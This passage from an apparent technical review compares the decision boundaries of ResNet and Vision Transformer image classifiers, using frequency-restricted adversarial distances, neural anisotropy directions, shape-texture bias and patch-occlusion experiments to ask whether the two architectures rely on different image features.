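If a ResNet and a ViT still have different decision boundaries after matched training, Somepalli and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of different inductive strategies. One way to make this precise is to ask which image features each network uses, such as outlines, textures or fine detail. Inferring these features from the boundaries is reasonable if each network's boundary lies close to an image in the directions that correspond to the features it uses, and far away in other directions.

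### Boundary distance and useful features

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) first tested this on synthetic data with one known feature. Each point had 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only random noise. They trained an MLP on 10,000 points and measured the shortest distance to its decision boundary when moving only along combinations of a few chosen directions (a subspace).

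The median distance to the decision boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. The distance was 27.9 within an unrestricted random subspace of the same size, because such a subspace usually contains a small component of the useful direction. Distances can therefore be used to identify the features a network uses only if the chosen directions roughly match those features.

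Nobody knows in advance which directions carry the features of photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to alternation from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). An image with two pixels has only one pattern of each kind:

l = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

At the point (0.5, 0.5), l is 0.71 and h is 0. If a classifier labels points by the sign of l + 0.1h, reaching the boundary from there requires lowering l by 0.71 or h by 7.1. The boundary is ten times as far away in the high-frequency direction because the classifier gives that component a tenth of the weight it gives l.

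DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted label. In tests on real images, the attack was restricted to small blocks of neighbouring frequencies. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the images at low frequencies and far from them at high frequencies. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the distance was similar across the whole range.

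To test whether these patterns were just properties of the networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On ImageNet, the distances to the decision boundary largely swapped too, though the new pattern wasn't an exact reversal of the old one.

They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 and trained a DenseNet on the filtered images. Its decision boundary was far from the images in high-frequency directions, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about three points lower than that of a network trained on ordinary images. The network trained on ordinary images scored 27.5% on the filtered ones. Low frequencies were therefore enough to classify most images correctly, but the ordinary network had come to depend on high frequencies as well.

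The data also strongly influence which features a network uses. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-50s to detect tumours in the same prostate tissue, imaged in two ways. With photographs of stained tissue, 51% of the network's sensitivity was to the finest detail tested. With infrared images, over 70% was to the lowest frequencies. Because a CNN's frequency preference can vary with the type of image, a comparison with a ViT applies only to the type used.

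### Preferences that exist before training

An architecture can still favour some directions over others. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a deliberately easy task. Every image is random noise except along one direction v, where its value is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, whatever v is. Most of the CNNs tested fitted 10,000 training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was high for some frequencies of v and poor for others, and logistic regression did better.

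The preferred directions can be estimated before training. Let f be the network's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to the image. For each direction v, compute

α(v) = average of (v · ∇f)² over many random sets of initial weights.

A high α means that an untrained network already responds strongly to changes along v. The neural anisotropy directions are perpendicular directions ranked by α. If a network starts by averaging two neighbouring pixels, for example, α is zero for the difference between them, and the network can't learn anything from that difference. Pooling layers, which do this kind of averaging, were a major source of the preferences. Without them, the CNNs performed about equally well at all frequencies.

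The ranking also affects what a network learns from photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues marked every CIFAR-10 training image with a faint artificial signal that revealed its label. When the signal lay along one of the first directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and did very badly on normal test images. When the signal lay along one of the last directions, the network learned to classify the photographs almost as if the signal weren't there.

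In a follow-up, *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) compared architectures directly. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and gave each image an extra channel that also revealed its group. An MLP always used the extra channel, where a flat boundary was enough to separate the groups. A ResNet-18 used it only when the signal lay along one of the network's first directions. Otherwise it used the photographs, even though this made it less accurate. Both networks had the same features available, so their architectures largely determined which they used.

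A claim about CNNs and ViTs requires this kind of evidence. The 2020 paper computes the directions only for CNNs and describes transformers as a natural next step. The calculation requires no training, so comparing a ResNet and a ViT this way would take little compute.

### High and low frequencies

Self-attention averages over patches, which smooths out rapid changes, so there is some reason to expect ViTs to rely more on low frequencies. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found that attention layers usually weakened the high frequencies in a ViT's feature maps, except in the early layers, while the ViT's MLP layers and a ResNet's convolutions strengthened high frequencies. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues mathematically that the other parts of a ViT can slow this smoothing but not prevent it.

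The smoothing acts across patches, though, rather than pixels. A fine checkerboard looks the same in every 16 by 16 patch, so averaging over patches preserves it. Only tests on images can show whether a ViT ignores fine detail.

Several such tests suggest that CNNs rely more on high frequencies than ViTs do. When Park and Kim added noise in narrow frequency bands, high-frequency noise hurt the ResNet most and low-frequency noise hurt the ViT most. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) removed high frequencies from ImageNet photographs and found that CNNs depended on them more than ViTs did. According to *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a ViT-B was better than a ResNet at classifying images that contained only low frequencies and worse when they contained only high ones. Swin and two other transformers with convolution-like or multi-scale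 designs used high frequencies better than the ViT-B did, so not all networks with attention share this weakness.

If these results reflect the features each network uses, a ResNet's boundary should be closer to the image than a ViT's is in high-frequency directions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* comes close to measuring this. It made adversarial examples that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01, kept only the low or the high frequencies of each perturbation, and added the result to the original image. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

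| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet in front | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-50 variant did about equally well against the low-frequency perturbations, but the ViT was far more accurate against the high-frequency ones. Patches alone don't explain this, because the MLP-Mixer uses them too. Attention alone doesn't explain it either, since the ViT lost its advantage when a ResNet processed the image first. ConvNeXt behaved like the other CNNs here, although it had resembled transformers in several earlier comparisons.

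The networks differed in their training, and the plain ViTs benefited from pre-training on ImageNet-21k. These differences probably don't explain the whole result, because a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images scored only 2.2% against the high-frequency perturbations. A more basic limitation is that filtering a finished perturbation doesn't give the shortest distance to the boundary at those frequencies.

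Other measurements seem to contradict the table. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) ran DeepFool on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet-50 but spread across the spectrum for a ViT-B/16. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found the same contrast. The ResNet-50 in *Hold me tight!* also had its nearest boundaries at low frequencies.

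The size of the frequency bands could explain much of the conflict. For a flat boundary, the distance within a subspace is inversely proportional to how steeply the class scores change within it. In the filtered attack, the low band had 32 × 32 = 1,024 frequencies and the high band had 192 × 192 = 36,864. Suppose the slope is 1 along each low frequency and 0.3 along each high one. An 8 × 8 block of low frequencies then has a combined slope of √64 × 1 = 8, and a high block of the same size has √64 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the boundary is 3.3 times as far away in the high block. For the whole bands, the slope is 32 in the low band and 57.6 in the high band, so the boundary is closer in the high band because it has 36 times as many frequencies.

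A similar effect could explain the DeepFool results. With these slopes, a map of the perturbation would look brightest at low frequencies even though the high band contained about three times as much of its total energy. The attacks also measure perturbation size differently. DeepFool minimises the straight-line distance, while the filtered attack limits the change to each pixel value. Running DeepFool on a matched ResNet and ViT in frequency blocks of the same size would resolve this directly.

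More recent work supports the difference but also shows that training can reduce it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred both adversarial examples and ordinary images, then gradually restored the finer detail. With only the lowest frequencies present, CNNs were about equally accurate on both, but transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the adversarial examples. The attacks on CNNs therefore worked mainly through middle and high frequencies, and those on transformers through low and middle ones. But two adversarially trained CNNs also had a gap at low frequencies, so self-attention isn't necessary for this pattern.

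A preference for low frequencies doesn't make transformers more robust in general. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found that transformers tended to be more vulnerable than CNNs to attacks that directly altered the strength or position of an image's wave patterns.

### Shape and texture

Park and Kim associate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and infer that attention favours shape. But frequency tests are weak evidence about shape, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies and broad stripes are a texture made mostly of low ones. Oh and colleagues also point out that high frequencies include edges, which help a network learn shapes.

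A more direct test uses images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same class, like the two equal pixels in the diagonal example. A conflicting image lies off the diagonal, where a network that uses shape and one that uses texture label it differently. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture.

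*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021) found that DeiT-S had a stronger shape bias than a ResNet-50 of similar size. However, only DeiT-S was trained with heavy augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Training can greatly change a ViT's shape bias. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S only on images with altered textures, its shape bias was 0.93, close to that of people, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 52.5%. Another DeiT-S, which learned partly from a CNN trained on such images, had a shape bias of 0.39 and an accuracy of 75.3%. Its additional output, trained specifically to use shape, had a bias of 0.47.

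Training can also push a ViT towards texture. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) trained ViT-B/16s only on images altered by patch transformations that destroyed most of the overall structure. The models' texture bias rose by 4.9 to 31.1 percentage points, depending on the transformation. A single shape-bias score therefore describes a trained network much better than it describes an architecture.

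If a ViT relies more on shape than a convolutional network does, it should keep the same label through a larger change in an object's texture. The conflict tests record the label only after the full texture change, so they show whether the network has crossed a decision boundary but not where. Repeating the test with several strengths of texture change would give a distance to the boundary, and the object would still be recognisable in every image.

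### Missing and shuffled patches

The largest reported difference between the architectures comes from hiding parts of images. Naseer and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen 16-by-16-pixel patches. With half of the patches missing, DeiT-S classified 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and a ResNet-50 0.1%. With 90% missing, the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly.

This test is a crude measurement of the decision boundary. If blacking out patches makes a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly, the straight line between the original and altered images must cross a boundary. This happened for almost every image that ResNet-50 normally classified correctly, but for a much smaller share of those that DeiT-S did.

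Attention probably does not explain the whole gap. Paul and Chen compared a ViT-L/16 with a large BiT ResNet that had similar pre-training, hiding square regions of 1,000 photographs instead of scattered patches. With half of each image hidden, the ViT's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and the ResNet's from 79% to 52%. The gap was 8.4 points, compared with almost 70 in the other study.

Two differences between the experiments probably matter. Scattered black patches add artificial edges to an image, and in the first study they lined up exactly with the ViT's patches. A ViT can then give little weight to the black patches, while a ResNet's filters mix black and visible pixels at every edge. DeiT's training recipe also includes random erasing and CutMix, so it was trained on images with missing and replaced regions. CutMix was enough to close the gap in Bai and colleagues' test with misleading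 texture patches.

Naseer and colleagues also shuffled the patches. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than CNNs did, and a ViT without position embeddings was even less affected. Shuffling destroys outlines, so a ViT evidently gets a lot of information from the contents of individual patches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it depends mainly on overall shape. Its boundary should therefore be farther from the original image than a ResNet's along a path that gradually scrambles the image, though accuracy, as with hidden patches, was measured only at chosen points.

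Networks may also differ in how they combine the parts of an image. One network might need to see a dog's ear, eye and nose together, while another might accept any one of them. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that transformers and ConvNeXts tended to combine many parts, while older CNNs and distilled transformers more often relied on any one of several smaller sets of parts. They identified the type of normalisation as an important cause, so the difference isn't simply between convolution and attention.

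This finding implies that if any one of three parts is enough for a label, hiding one or two never changes it and the image crosses the boundary only when all three are hidden, whereas if the network needs all three, hiding any one crosses the boundary. Fading the parts out separately and in combination would test this. The ResNet-50's collapse is also more puzzling in this light, because a network that accepts any of several parts should be robust to missing ones. The black patches may have disrupted its classification in some way other than by removing evidence.

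Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) studied sensitivity, or how easily random changes to single patches alter a network's output. Transformers were less sensitive than CNNs on image tasks. This result predicts that a ViT's decision boundary is farther from an image than a CNN's when only one patch can change. Random changes test this only partly, because they can easily miss a nearby boundary. An attack restricted to one patch at a time would be a stronger test.

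### Different representations of the same function

One could also compare strategies by looking inside the networks. Raghu and colleagues found that representations are more similar across a ViT's layers than across a ResNet's. The two networks clearly process images differently, but this doesn't establish that they use different features to choose a label.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses two-layer linear networks to show that networks with different hidden layers can compute the same function. Suppose one network's first layer passes on x₁ and x₂ unchanged and its second layer adds them. Another network multiplies x₂ by 10 in its first layer and by 0.1 in its second. Both compute x₁ + x₂, so they have the same decision boundary, but x₂ dominates the second network's hidden layer. Networks with identical hidden layers can also compute different functions,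 for example if one adds the hidden values and the other subtracts them.

Braun and colleagues prove that networks that compute the same function can have almost arbitrary hidden representations, unless some further requirement restricts them. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces the representations to reflect the task, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not. Their simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results. The hidden representations of a ResNet and a ViT can therefore suggest which features to test, but the test has to examine how each network's output responds when those features change.

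### Unused freedom or a different strategy

Even a real difference in how two networks respond may be unrelated to how they achieve low test error. Braun and colleagues divide the directions of input space into three groups. The training data varies along directions in the first two groups, but only those in the first help predict the answer. The data does not vary along directions in the third. Training must make a network ignore variation along the second group, but it does not constrain how the network responds to the third.

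The diagonal example shows how this can mislead. Model A labels points by the sign of x₁, which is the sign of l + h. Since h is zero for every data point, it doesn't help the model classify them. But at (0.5, 0.5), the model's boundary is 0.71 away in both the low- and high-frequency directions, so h appears to be as important as l.

The synthetic data in *Hold me tight!* don't have this problem, because all 99 irrelevant directions contain noise. Its CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative about how a network behaves in directions the training data don't constrain. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet on ordinary images, then continued training it on images without high frequencies. The new images didn't require the network to change its response to high frequencies, but its boundaries in those directions moved far away from the images. At least in this CNN, boundaries tended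 to disappear once the data no longer supported them, though a ViT may behave differently.

This objection applies especially to the maps through three photographs. If the ViT's extra "automobile" region exists only because the ViT defaults to that label for unfamiliar blends, the region still reflects a difference in inductive bias, but it is not evidence that the ViT recognises photographs by different features.

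The frequency results are less vulnerable, because a slightly blurred photograph still has a correct label and the architectures differ in how accurately they predict it. Half-blackened images also have correct labels, but they are much less natural. If a typical pixel value is 0.5, blackening half of an ImageNet input moves it a Euclidean distance of about 137, compared with 12.2 for an attack that changes every value by 8/255.

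A stricter test would train a ResNet and a ViT with the same recipe, once on ordinary photographs and once on photographs with the high frequencies removed, using several random seeds. If the ResNet had relied on fine detail more than the ViT, removing that detail from training should shift its boundaries along high-frequency directions more than the ViT's, and improve its accuracy on blurred photographs more. If the two architectures' boundaries differed just as much when both were trained without fine detail, the difference would be better explained by how each architecture classifies inputs in regions that the training data don't cover.
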